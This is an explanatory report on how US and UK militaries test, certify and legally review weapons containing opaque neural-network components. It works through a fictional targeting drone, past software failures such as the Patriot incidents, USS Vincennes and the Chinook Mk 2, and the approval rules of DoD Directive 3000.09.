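# How Militaries Verify Weapon Systems That Contain Opaque Learned Components

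## What militaries check, and why learned components are hard to check

Before armed forces issue a new weapon to units, engineers compare it with its written requirements, troops try it in realistic conditions, safety authorities certify it, and lawyers decide whether its use would be lawful. Militaries developed these checks for machines and software whose behavior a designer could specify in advance and an inspector could then look for. Some weapons now contain learned components, which are parts, usually neural networks, whose behavior comes from training data rather than written rules. These components are opaque, meaning nobody can in practice work out what they will do by inspecting their code or parameters.

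### The checks and the offices that make them

Verification is checking that a system meets its written requirements, and validation is checking that it does what its users need in the conditions where they intend to use it. A rangefinder that meets its specified accuracy on a clear day but is useless to a crew that fights in dust would pass verification and fail validation. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which governs operational testing, uses the terms more narrowly, defining them only for models and simulations, such as a computer simulation of a missile's flight. A trained neural network is also called a "model", and the department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns testers not to confuse the two senses.

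Most of the evidence for verification and validation comes from testing, which has two main forms. Developmental testing takes place during design, to find faults and check technical requirements. Operational testing has typical users operate the system in realistic conditions, to judge whether it works in service. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, describes the traditional sequence for aircraft. A system that fails developmental testing goes back to its engineers. One that passes moves on to operational testing, and if it fails there it returns to the developmental testers. Under the US Department of Defense instruction, the manufacturer's employees may do only what they would do for the system on real missions during operational tests, which keeps the developer's experts from giving it extra help to pass.

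Certification is a formal finding by an authority that a system meets a standard, such as fitness to fly or the ability to exchange data with other forces. Some authorities ask for a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In the United States, the program manager, the official who runs the purchase, determines which certifications a weapon needs.

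A weapons review is a state's legal check that a new weapon can be used in accordance with international law. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether using the weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The procedure is also called a legal review or an Article 36 review (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute [SIPRI], 2017). The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016) extends the procedure to software that processes target data, which would include a neural network that picks out vehicles for attack. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews new weapons under its own policy.

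The table shows who does what. Its American entries on testing are based on *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

| Check | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Developmental testing | Contractors and the military departments' test organizations; the Pentagon's Developmental Test, Evaluation and Assessments office has oversight | Contractors and the Ministry of Defence's procurement teams |
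| Operational testing | An independent test agency in each military department; the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) has oversight | Trials units of the armed services |
| Certification | A separate authority for each standard, such as the Joint Interoperability Test Command for data exchange | For aircraft, the Military Aviation Authority |
| Weapons review | Lawyers of the military departments | Military lawyers at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre |

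An executive order of September 2025 gave the Department of Defense a secondary name, the Department of War, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Formally changing the name would require an act of Congress, according to Vincent's *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026). The department's 2024 testing policies use the older name. The Department of War's *Developmental Test and Evaluation* page now lists the developmental test office under the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering.

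On November 13, 2026, the Pentagon also announced that its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office had become the Super Intelligence Office (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). The change follows a presidential order that federal agencies call AI "super intelligence", and Vincent points out that the new name does not reflect any new technology. Under the 2024 instruction, the office issues guidance on testing AI and helps develop common test tools, while the operational test agencies run the tests. In August 2025, the deputy secretary put the office in the charge of the under secretary who also oversees developmental testing.

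In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered DOT&E to cut civilian staff and drop any function that was redundant or not required by law. The figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorized civilian positions that May, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. The military departments still run their own operational tests, so a program that leaves the list is still tested, but it loses a second assessment from outside the service that wants the weapon.

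The UK Ministry of Defence is also reconsidering its rules. Its *Review of the regulatory system governing uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence* (2026), which opened in February, aims to make regulation as permissive and simple as possible. The review has to work within an existing policy, restated by the Military Aviation Authority (2026). Under that policy, where Parliament has exempted a military activity from civil safety law, the ministry's own regulation should keep the activity at least as safe as that law would, so far as is reasonably practicable.

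### A fictional drone

One example is an armed drone whose camera feeds a neural network. The network's task is to find vehicles in the video and nominate the armored fighting vehicles among them as possible targets. An operator sees the video and a box on the screen for each nomination. The operator is responsible for telling friend from foe, and the drone cannot fire until the operator approves the strike.

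The drone's operating envelope, the stated conditions in which the force may use it, has five parts:

- daylight, with visibility of at least 5 kilometers;
- a height of 500 to 1,500 meters above the ground;
- open or lightly wooded country;
- no snow;
- no more than four other vehicles for every armored one.

Within that envelope, the network must keep to a wrong-target rate of at most 1 in 100. This rate is the average share of the vehicles it nominates that are not armored fighting vehicles, counted before the operator accepts or rejects the nominations.

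The required wrong-target rate means little without the limit on other vehicles. Suppose the network nominates 95 percent of the armored vehicles it sees and mistakenly nominates 0.2 percent of the others. Among 1,000 armored vehicles and 4,000 others, it makes 950 correct nominations and 8 wrong ones, a wrong-target rate of about 0.8 percent. If the same drone flies over a highway with 1,000 armored vehicles and 100,000 others, it makes 200 wrong nominations out of 1,150, or about 17 percent. The rate rises because there are more other vehicles to nominate by mistake, even though the network is just as good at telling vehicles apart.

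### How a network gets its behavior

A neural network is a very long formula. The drone's network takes in an image as a grid of numbers. It multiplies those numbers by adjustable values called parameters, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums, and repeats these steps through many layers. It then outputs a probability for each label, such as "armored vehicle" or "truck". Before training, the parameters are mostly random, so its answers are too.

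Developers then assemble a large set of images that people have labeled. For each image the training program computes an error, commonly *L* = −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If the network gives the right label a probability of 0.2, the error is about 1.6; at 0.9 it is about 0.1. Calculus yields, for every parameter *w*, the slope ∂*L*/∂*w*, which is how fast the error would grow if that parameter grew. The program moves each parameter a small step the other way:

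*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

where η sets the size of the step. In practice it averages the slopes over a batch of images before each step, and it repeats the process many thousands of times. At no point does anyone write a rule about turrets or tracks. If most of the armored vehicles in the training images stand on churned mud, the network may come to treat mud as a sign of armor, because doing so also lowers the error.

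In the ordinary software that controls the drone's weapon, by contrast, a reviewer can trace a requirement to specific code. If the weapon must not fire without the operator's approval, the reviewer can find the lines that test for approval and check that no other path through the program reaches the firing command. No line of code corresponds to the requirement that the network should not nominate ambulances. Training on each image, whether or not it showed an ambulance, adjusted the same parameters, and many of those parameters contribute to every answer. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, computer-vision models may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and these generally have no straightforward interpretation in terms of the model's inputs and outputs. Interpretability methods, which examine a network's inner workings, explain part of how it works.

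Reviewers can still trace where the images came from, who labeled them, which version of the training program ran, and how the trained network scored in tests. Not every system sold as AI raises this difficulty. The guidebook treats programs that follow rules written by people, such as expert systems, as "just software", to which standard software tests apply.

### Four separate problems

Official accounts tend to give a single list of reasons why such components are hard to test. The guidebook lists unpredictable outputs, sensitivity to small changes in input, opacity, the large number of parameters, dependence on the training data and rapid configuration changes together. It helps to separate four problems, because a remedy for one may not help with the others, and because ordinary complex software already has a version of each.

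**Incomplete specification.** Nobody can write down in full what the drone's network should do. The 1-in-100 rate constrains its average performance but not which images it may get wrong. A complete specification would give the right answer for every possible view of every vehicle, in any permitted light and behind any hedge, and engineers who could write one would not need to train a network. The National Academies committee is certain that deployed models will meet conditions their training data did not represent. Requirements for conventional software also have gaps, but when programmers find one, they can usually state the missing rule and write code that follows it. The drone's developers can only add images, retrain, and measure whether the error is gone.

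Testers never try every condition, so they rely on some understanding of the system to predict its behavior between the conditions they did try. A wing that behaves well at 300 and 400 knots will probably behave well at 350, because aerodynamics links its behavior at all three speeds. The Pentagon's developmental test office writes in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that machine learning lacks any comparable theory, and that such systems often react chaotically to small variations in input. A well-trained classifier gives the same label to most slightly altered images, so "chaotically" is too strong for the everyday case, but testers cannot tell beforehand which alterations will change the label. Even if the drone's network correctly nominates a truck at 600 and 800 meters, those results do not establish what it will do at 700 meters, or when the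 same truck carries a tarpaulin.

Large conventional programs can also be hard to understand, because they may run to millions of lines and the vendor may withhold the source code. But an engineer with access and enough time can trace a particular failure to particular instructions, which is rarely possible with a neural network. Testers may not know that a system contains a network. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends contract terms that require suppliers to disclose which elements of a system use AI techniques of this kind, so that users and testers are told about any "hidden AI".

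A system **varies between runs** if the same input can produce different outputs. Many language models do so by design, because they pick each word partly at random. The drone's network, however, gives the same answer for the same image when its parameters are fixed, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. It can still look erratic on a test range, because successive frames of one vehicle differ slightly and the box may appear in one frame but not the next. Replaying the recorded frames would produce the same two answers, because the difference comes from the network's sensitivity to its input, not from chance. Repeating a single frame would therefore teach engineers nothing about that sensitivity. Conventional software can be less repeatable, since programs that run several tasks at once sometimes fail only when events arrive in a particular order.

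**Change after approval.** Retraining produces a new set of parameters, and so a component that nobody has tested. A force can avoid this by freezing the drone's parameters on the day of approval, but the network then stays the same while enemy vehicles, camouflage and terrain change. The developmental test office describes AI systems as continuously evolving and regards fixed configurations for testing as a thing of the past. Many developers do work this way, but the technology does not require it.

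Software patches raised the same question long before neural networks did. But a patch changes lines that a reviewer can list, and engineers can often argue that the rest of the program will behave as before. Retraining can change every parameter at once, so a network that has learned to recognize a new tank may have become worse at recognizing an old one. The National Academies committee therefore wants a retrained model evaluated under both the old conditions and the new. It also concludes that the established Air Force process, which clearly separates developmental from operational testing, fails when applied to AI. The argument is strongest for models that developers retrain continually. A frozen network can still go through developmental and then operational testing, although the specification and the mechanism still pose the same problems.

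Existing rules call for new checks when a weapon changes. The Department of Defense instruction calls for follow-on operational tests after modifications, and for more dynamic tests of systems that evolve quickly, such as AI-enabled ones. British lawyers review a weapon again after any change in its use or capability. The UK Ministry of Defence text, written in 2016, does not settle whether retraining the drone's network on another thousand images counts as a change in capability.

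## What past weapon-software failures show about verification

Militaries had trouble verifying weapon software long before any of it was learned from data. Official inquiries into three air defense failures and one disputed helicopter approval describe what testers had checked, what they had missed and who knew about it. The cases are not a representative sample, because most software faults never lead to a public inquiry. But GAO's *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems* found that flawed testing was common. Some programs tested against inaccurate models, and others did not test the whole system together.

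### Patriot at Dhahran, 1991

On February 25, 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. An Army battery of Patriot air defense missiles was guarding the air base there but never fired. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the battery's computer converted time.

When Patriot's radar detected an object, the computer predicted where the object would be next and processed only the radar returns from a limited area around that point, called the range gate. If the object appeared inside the gate, the computer confirmed it as a Scud and kept tracking it. The prediction depended on the object's speed and the time of the last detection. The system's clock counted time as a whole number of tenths of a second, so the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds.

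A binary computer cannot store 0.1 exactly. In decimal, one third becomes 0.333 and so on forever; in binary, one tenth becomes 0.000110011001100 and so on forever. Patriot's registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, had only 24 bits, so the computer cut the digits off. GAO's figures match a cut after 23 binary places, which gives

838,860 ÷ 2²³ ≈ 0.0999999046

This is about 0.0000000954 less than a tenth. The shortfall counts once for every tick of the clock, and in 100 hours the clock ticks 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 times:

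3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

The range gate moves by roughly this error multiplied by the target's speed. GAO calculated the shift for several running times:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

GAO's distances imply a Scud flying at about 2,000 meters per second. Elsewhere, GAO gives the speed as 3,750 miles per hour, which would make the shift after 100 hours about 575 meters. The difference does not affect the conclusion, because Patriot lost its target once the gate had shifted by 50 percent, which took about 20 hours, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

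The Army designed Patriot for use in Europe against aircraft flying at up to twice the speed of sound, and expected it to move every few hours. Used that way, the system would never have run long enough for the error to matter. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in one place and faced missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound. A day-long endurance test would have exposed the fault, but the Army ran one only after the attack. A reviewer could also have found it by multiplying the rounding error by the expected running time.

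The Army also had a warning. US commanders had decided against attaching data recorders to their Patriots for fear that the recorders would shut the systems down, but Israeli commanders used them, and on February 11 the Patriot project office received Israeli data showing a 20 percent shift after 8 hours. Because the shift grows in proportion to time, it would reach 50 percent after 8 × 50 ÷ 20 = 20 hours. Army officials did not calculate this because they assumed that other users did not run their systems for that long. They released corrected software on February 16, and on February 21 they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that meant. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

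Even with a correct clock, Patriot might still have failed to intercept the missile. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews a long public dispute over how well the system worked in that war.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On March 22 a battery in Kuwait hit a British Tornado returning to base and killed both crew members. On April 2 Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

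Patriot's computer classifies objects partly by their flight path and partly by whether they answer an electronic query known as identification friend or foe (IFF). The Tornado was descending toward its airfield and did not answer the query. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) attributes this to a fault in the aircraft's IFF equipment, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery.

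The software had followed its rules. Programmers had based its criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles on the many such missiles available worldwide. This made the criteria very broad, and a descending Tornado met them. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Verification against the written criteria would not have revealed the problem, because the fault was in the criteria. Validation could have revealed it, for instance by feeding the computer the planned return routes of friendly aircraft with their IFF switched off.

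The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training covered generic threats, not Iraqi ones or false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew was isolated because its main communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The battery also lacked the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed procedures and rules of engagement, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but it listed the rules among the causes.

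Less is public about the downing of the F/A-18. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that two batteries and a command center all mistook the jet for a missile. Their agreement would have been weak confirmation if all three relied on the same kind of radar data and software.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside Pentagon advisers, examined both incidents. It judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success because batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas and probably stopped every one. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so the two shootdowns amount to an error rate of about 1 in 20,000 sorties. But the board's account lists only 11 targets, nine missiles and two aircraft, so 18 percent of the targets were friendly. As with the drone over the highway, a low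 error rate still produced a large share of wrong targets.

Patriot operated largely automatically, which the board considered necessary against heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to conditions over Iraq. A realistic test would have needed thousands of friendly flights and very few enemy missiles. The military's main IFF system had also performed poorly in many earlier exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It recommended giving operators more control over Patriot's major actions, supported by new software, displays and training.

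### USS Vincennes, 1988

More operator control helps only if the operators read the system correctly. On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner carrying about 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system combined radar tracks with other information and displayed them on consoles and large screens. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Aegis "functioned as designed". Its tapes show an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code, but the crew told the captain it was an Iranian F-14 descending toward the ship.

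The investigators could largely explain the F-14 report. An operator had aimed an IFF query at the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. He had to move the query area by hand to follow the aircraft, and he left it on the airfield for almost 90 seconds. A military aircraft on the ground probably answered, and unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried its signal to the ship. The operator thought the reply came from the airliner. Aegis's main computer, which matched codes to tracks, held only the civilian code.

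The reports of a descent are harder to explain. The large screens that the captain and his advisers watched could not show live altitude, although the individual consoles could. In the half minute before the captain fired, one operator reported that the aircraft was descending, when it was above 11,000 feet and still climbing. The investigators thought he might have read out the range as the altitude. Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he was convinced he was watching an attack and unconsciously made the data fit. An officer advising the captain had the correct altitude on his console but did not check it. In its first public account, the Pentagon also said the airliner was diving. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out this error after the investigators had studied the tapes.

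Aegis's handling of track numbers could also cause confusion. It first labeled the airliner 4474, then switched to 4131, the number another American ship was using. About three minutes later, a British ship reported a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away under the old number, 4474. The investigators ruled out a mix-up in the data link, although an operator on Vincennes briefly called up the reused number.

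Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. The investigating admiral, William Fogarty, wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis's data alone. The head of Central Command thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered warnings and had taken off from a military airfield. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the aircraft.

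The investigators rated the ship's equipment, training and readiness as satisfactory, but those findings did not establish whether a crew in the middle of a gunfight could get the right altitude from the displays. An operational test with an overloaded crew and an airliner that was hard to identify could have shown this. Afterward, the head of Central Command suggested battle simulations that measure how stress affects operators, and the chairman proposed showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

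Misidentification remains a problem for the Navy. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to the military news site Task & Purpose. Janes reported that the Navy blamed a lack of joint training and cohesion across the strike group, and crew members who did not speak up forcefully enough.

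### The Chinook Mk 2

Testers raised problems with the Chinook Mk 2's engine software before the aircraft entered service. The Chinook is a transport helicopter, not a weapon, but it went through the same kind of military approval. In the early 1990s the Royal Air Force upgraded its fleet and fitted the engines with a computer, the Full Authority Digital Electronic Control (FADEC). The contractor EDS-Scicon began an independent review of the FADEC's code in 1993 and abandoned it after finding 485 anomalies in less than a fifth of the code, according to Computer Weekly's *Chinook report slams flawed MoD procurement methods*. An anomaly is not necessarily a dangerous fault, and the reviewers stopped before they could determine how many of these were dangerous.

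The ministry's flight testers at the Aircraft and Armament Experimental Establishment could not verify the software either. Philip, Forsyth and colleagues (2011) recount in *The Mull of Kintyre Review* that the testers also could not adequately quantify the FADEC's unpredictable performance. The testers wrote of an "unquantifiable risk" and declined to support the aircraft's release. They proposed precautions in case it flew anyway, including extra checks before takeoff and a rule that pilots should land as soon as possible if an engine behaved strangely. They also recommended a weight limit of 18 tonnes, so that the helicopter could land acceptably on one engine. In November 1993 the responsible official issued an interim release that made these precautions mandatory, and the RAF put the aircraft into service. Full release followed in September 1998, after the manufacturer had updated the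 software.

The precautions could limit the harm from a fault that the pilots noticed in time, but they did not show how often the software would go wrong, which the testers had been unable to establish.

On June 2, 1994, a Chinook Mk 2 flew into a hillside on the Mull of Kintyre in Scotland, killing all 29 people on board. The cause remains unknown. An RAF board thought the pilots had most probably chosen too shallow a climb, and two senior officers then found both pilots grossly negligent. Philip and colleagues recommended setting the negligence finding aside, because RAF rules allowed it only where there was "absolutely no doubt whatsoever". They did not blame the software. The engineer who examined the wreckage concluded that both engines were working normally, and he found no malfunction that could have contributed, except possibly in the radar altimeter. But the helicopter carried no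 flight recorders and fire had damaged most of the wreckage, so he could not confirm that the aircraft had been sound.

In 2000, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that faults in the Chinook's engine-control system (FADEC) made it very difficult to rule out a technical cause for the crash, according to Computer Weekly's *Chinook*. Families and other campaigners applied for a judicial review in September 2025, Channel 4 News' *Chinook crash* reports. The decision to release the aircraft can be judged without knowing the cause of the crash, because the officials knew in 1993 that nobody had verified the software and accepted the risk.

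Insisting on verification also has drawbacks. In 2001 the UK Ministry of Defence acquired eight Chinook Mk 3s without securing access to their source code, and then could not show that the cockpit electronics met airworthiness standards. The Public Accounts Committee (2009) blamed the program for a shortage of helicopters in Afghanistan that put British troops at greater risk.

### What would change with a learned component

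Most of the cases involve more than one type of failure.

| Type of failure | Where it occurred |
|---|---|
| Error in the code | Dhahran; possibly the Chinook, where the review stopped early |
| Use outside the conditions that designers had assumed | Dhahran; Patriot in 2003 |
| Code that correctly follows a bad rule | Patriot in 2003 |
| Crew that misreads the system or trusts it too much | Vincennes; Patriot in 2003 |
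| Known problem that officials left unresolved | Dhahran; Patriot in 2003; the Chinook |

Errors are harder to find when a system's behavior comes from training. GAO's auditors read Patriot's programs, identified the machine instructions that caused the drift, and checked the Army's correction by redoing the arithmetic. If the drone's network flagged an ambulance as a target, engineers would have no faulty instruction to look for.

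Using a weapon outside its expected conditions is also more dangerous when it contains a neural network. Patriot's clock error grew linearly with running time, so the Israeli measurement was enough to predict when the system would fail. Testers have no comparable formula for predicting when a neural network will fail.

Bad rules are harder to spot in a network than in hand-written code. The British board could read Patriot's criteria and say they were too broad, whereas testers would have to search for a network's weaknesses by trial. Even so, a network trained on enough recordings of landing aircraft might have recognized the Tornado where the hand-written criteria failed. Testers would have difficulty showing that in advance, especially if the recordings included few aircraft with broken IFF.

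Crew errors depend less on whether the software was written by programmers or trained. The drone's operator can check each nomination against the video, just as the officers on Vincennes could have checked the aircraft's altitude. But an operator who has watched the network get 99 nominations right may not check the next one carefully.

These cases are a limited guide to learned components because people wrote the code in all four systems. None involved a fault specific to training, such as a network learning to treat mud as a sign of armor, so they cannot show how common such faults would be. They also give no reason to treat hand-written software as a safe baseline.

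Whether officials act on a warning has little to do with training data. Paperwork can also hide a gap in the evidence, as the inquiry into the 2006 loss of an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft found. But the Chinook's testers were checking code that its manufacturer could revise until they were satisfied, and no revision would let them verify a neural network by reading it. An authority would therefore have to either reject every network or decide what other evidence was good enough.

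## Which approvals an autonomous weapon needs

In the United States, a weapon that chooses its own targets may need approval from three senior Pentagon officials, once before formal development and again before troops use it. The rules are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). These approvals are in addition to the usual tests, certifications and weapons review. Whether a weapon needs them depends on what it does without a person, not on whether it contains a neural network.

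The 2023 text is due for replacement. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. The order is part of *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which aims to speed up the use of AI in national security. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still treated the 2023 text as in force on September 23, and the department does not appear to have published a new version by the start of December.

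### Classifying the weapon

A program first has to establish whether the weapon or an operator selects the targets. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator and time the shot. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

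The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a group of targets, but it must be a particular group, such as one formation of enemy tanks, rather than all tanks of a certain model. A homing missile that locks on after launch also counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximize the chance that it will find only the targets the crew selected.

The directive does not cover mines, cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons. An unarmed scout drone could therefore fall outside the directive even if it carried the same neural network as an armed drone and its reports led to strikes.

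Semi-autonomous weapons do not need senior review. Neither do three kinds of autonomous weapon:

- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, and that target equipment, not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels in the same way;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack.

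The exemption for defending bases seems to fit a Patriot battery that engages missiles automatically while its crew can stop it. The battery may have only seconds to react, which is a good reason to allow autonomy, but the 2003 shootdowns of friendly aircraft showed the danger. Exempt weapons must still go through testing and legal review. The under secretary for acquisition must also ensure that the department's rules require programs to document each exemption before formal development and again before fielding.

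### The drone in the flowchart

The directive includes a flowchart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. Its first question is whether an earlier approval covers the weapon or the military intends to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon. The example drone's operator approves each strike, so the drone is semi-autonomous and can proceed without senior review. A change in how the drone attacks could make senior review necessary, even if the network stayed the same.

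| How the drone attacks | Class | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| The operator approves each vehicle | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The operator selects one column of vehicles, and the drone attacks only that column | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The operator sends the drone to attack any armored vehicle in a valley | Autonomous | Yes |
| The drone selects vehicles and attacks unless the operator stops it | Operator-supervised | Yes |
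| The operator approves each vehicle, but the drone selects its own targets if the radio link fails | Autonomous, because one of its modes is | Yes |

The exemptions for autonomous weapons would not help, because the drone uses lethal force and hunts for vehicles instead of defending something.

The operator's approval also affects how many of the network's errors end in a strike. Suppose 10 of the network's 1,000 nominations are wrong, the most its requirement allows. If the operator rejects nine of those 10 and approves the 990 correct ones, one strike in 991 hits the wrong kind of vehicle. If the drone attacks without approval, 10 strikes in 1,000 do. An operator who approved every nomination would produce the same 10 wrong strikes, yet the drone would still count as semi-autonomous, because the classification depends on whether the operator has control over the decision, not on how well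 the operator uses it.

Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that US policy does not require a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each attack, though many people, including Pentagon officials, believe it does. The policy requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. A commander might exercise that judgment by deciding when, where and against what kind of target to launch the drone, without approving individual vehicles. A weapon whose operator selects every target can avoid senior review, and the reviewers may also approve weapons that work without such an operator.

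### What the senior reviewers check

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the review before formal development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the one before fielding. All three officials in each review must approve. A working group supports them and advises programs on whether they need a review. Its members include department lawyers and staff from DOT&E, the department's AI office and the Joint Staff.

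For most programs, formal development begins after engineers have completed and reviewed a preliminary design. Earlier research does not need approval. Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in 2023 that the directive does not cover science and technology work, according to Breaking Defense.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
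|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations show that the equipment, doctrine and training allow it |
| Limits on attacks | The weapon keeps to the intended time and area, or else stops or asks the operator | No separate item |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use take account of it | No separate item |
| Failures | The design minimizes their probability and consequences | Safety and security measures are in place, and someone monitors changes in conditions, input data and use |
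| Testing | Plans exist for tests in realistic conditions | Tests assess performance in realistic conditions and show that engineers can correct the system quickly |
| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate, and operators can readily understand the design and controls |
| AI | Plans exist to follow the department's AI ethical principles | Use of the AI will follow those principles |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a review |

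The directive sets no pass mark for any of this. Testing plans must reach "a sufficient standard consistent with the potential consequences" of attacking something by mistake. Minimizing failures means reducing the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not to the lowest level possible. The under secretary for research and engineering is supposed to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive does not contain them. If the drone selected its own targets and was wrong 1 time in 100, the reviewers could approve or reject it without contradicting the directive.

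An approved weapon needs both reviews again if the earlier approval no longer covers it because of changes to its algorithms, missions, environments or targets, or to the countermeasures the department expects from an enemy. Suppose the reviewers had approved an autonomous version of the drone for use without snow. Retraining it to work in snow would probably require new reviews, because the environment would be different. Retraining it on another thousand images of the same kind of terrain might not, even though that could change every parameter in the network.

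### What the directive requires of a learned component

The testing rules apply to all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including those that do not need senior review. Each must go through "rigorous hardware and software" verification and validation, and realistic developmental and operational testing. The tests must include enemies who adapt and use countermeasures. For the drone, that means vehicle crews who try to fool the network with camouflage and decoys. Testers must also analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior", which the 2012 version attributed to the effects of complex surroundings on the system.

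Two testing rules are specific to AI. Testers must show that the AI is robust "according to design requirements", so the rule is only as strict as those requirements. They must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon's autonomy algorithms on new input data, which for a neural network presumably means retraining it.

A system changed after its initial operational tests must undergo further verification and testing, as directed by DOT&E, to show that the changes have not degraded critical safety features. Testers must also look for new operating states. The drone's states might be searching, tracking, waiting for approval and attacking, and engineers can record the allowed transitions between them in a table called a state transition matrix. This method works well for conventional control software, but retraining could cause the drone's network to nominate ambulances as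 targets without changing the states or the table. A search for new states would probably miss that error, though the general duty to retest after changes would still cover the retraining.

A weapon has to meet these testing rules whether or not DOT&E oversees it. But DOT&E judges whether the evidence is good enough only for programs it oversees, and the list of those programs has become much shorter since 2024.

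None of the testing rules requires anyone to know how the network reaches its answers. The closest requirement in the directive is a design rule that a weapon's technology and data should be, to an appropriate degree, "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". This could mean that engineers must understand the network's mechanism. The directive lists "explainable" separately from "auditable", so the word presumably requires more than good record-keeping. But the directive does not define the word, identify the relevant personnel or describe what evidence would be enough. The drone's manufacturer could argue that it meets the rule because its engineers can explain where the training images came from, how training works and in what conditions the network tends to fail.

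The lists that senior reviewers use do not repeat this rule. They refer to the department's AI ethical principles, one of which calls for "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods" and mentions transparent and auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation. A developer could supply all of these without knowing why the network nominated a particular truck. Before fielding, the reviewers also verify that trained operators can readily understand the system's design, but an operator mainly needs to know what the drone will do and how to stop it.

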